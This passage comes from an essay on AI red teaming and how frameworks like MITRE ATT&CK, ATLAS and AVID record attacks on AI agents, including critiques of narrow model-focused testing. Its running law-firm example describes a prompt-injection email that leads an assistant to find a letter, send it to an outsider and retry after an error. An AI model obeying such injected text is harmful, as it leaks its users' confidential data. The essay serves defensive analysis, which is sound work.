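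Part of this gap could be filled without new techniques. Whether a person or an agent chose the next step could be recorded with the other facts about the actor, and the order of the steps could be recorded in the attack chain. But a defender who searches a database by technique number would find neither. A separate tag for the degree of autonomy might be enough, and it would also work for agents that act when no attacker is involved.

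In October 2026, MITRE added techniques to ATT&CK that target or use AI, but these may not resolve Anthropic's complaint, which is about how an agent combines many actions. A technique for writing malware with a model, for instance, would describe only one action.

The law firm would benefit from recording whether the tester or the assistant made each decision in a chain, because two findings could list the same techniques but require different amounts of effort from an attacker. If the tester had to write a new prompt at every step, a real attacker would need time and skill. If the assistant found the letter, chose a way to send it and retried after an error, the attacker would need to send only one email.

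### Whether red teaming has become too narrow

Some critics think the problem starts with red teaming itself, before anyone chooses a label. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that an exercise meant to challenge an organisation's assumptions has turned into a search for flaws in models. They also object that AI companies mostly test what they have already built. Two of the three belong to the group that runs AVID.

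Their alternative tests the whole system as well as the model. It covers seven stages: the first idea, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At the first stage, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI. At the last, it would check what happens to stored data and to people who still depend on the system.

The criticism has some force against the published examples, because three of Microsoft's five operations tested something close to a bare model, and their weakness fields mostly listed its training as the cause. It has less force against the frameworks. Majumdar and colleagues themselves recommend using ATT&CK to structure and automate much of the routine testing. They also cite Bullwinkel and colleagues to support their complaint that many testers neglect the finished product. The Copilot record in ATLAS follows an attack through email, retrieval,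 a link filter and a Teams service, so the vocabulary can describe much more than a model.

Narrow tests also have an advantage, because a developer can rerun an attack after a repair and compare the results. Two panels that discuss whether a product should exist may reach different conclusions for reasons nobody can measure. Majumdar and colleagues concede that they assume cybersecurity methods will transfer to AI, an assumption that may not hold for systems whose behaviour varies and depends on their social setting.

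For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work closely with those who do. They found that resistance and inertia inside organisations made red teaming less effective, and that some harms to vulnerable users went unnoticed until after release. Drawing on earlier research, they warn that red teaming can become a formality when its results are hard to evaluate. A coverage target could encourage this, because a manager can check a percentage much more easily than the quality of an attack.

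The reviewer can check whether every recorded weakness concerns the model. If so, the team has probably not examined the permissions, the display or the original design. At the law firm, someone should ask why the assistant can email outsiders when its job is to summarise messages. No cell in the ATLAS matrix would prompt that question, yet removing the permission would prevent every attack in which the assistant emails a letter to an outsider.
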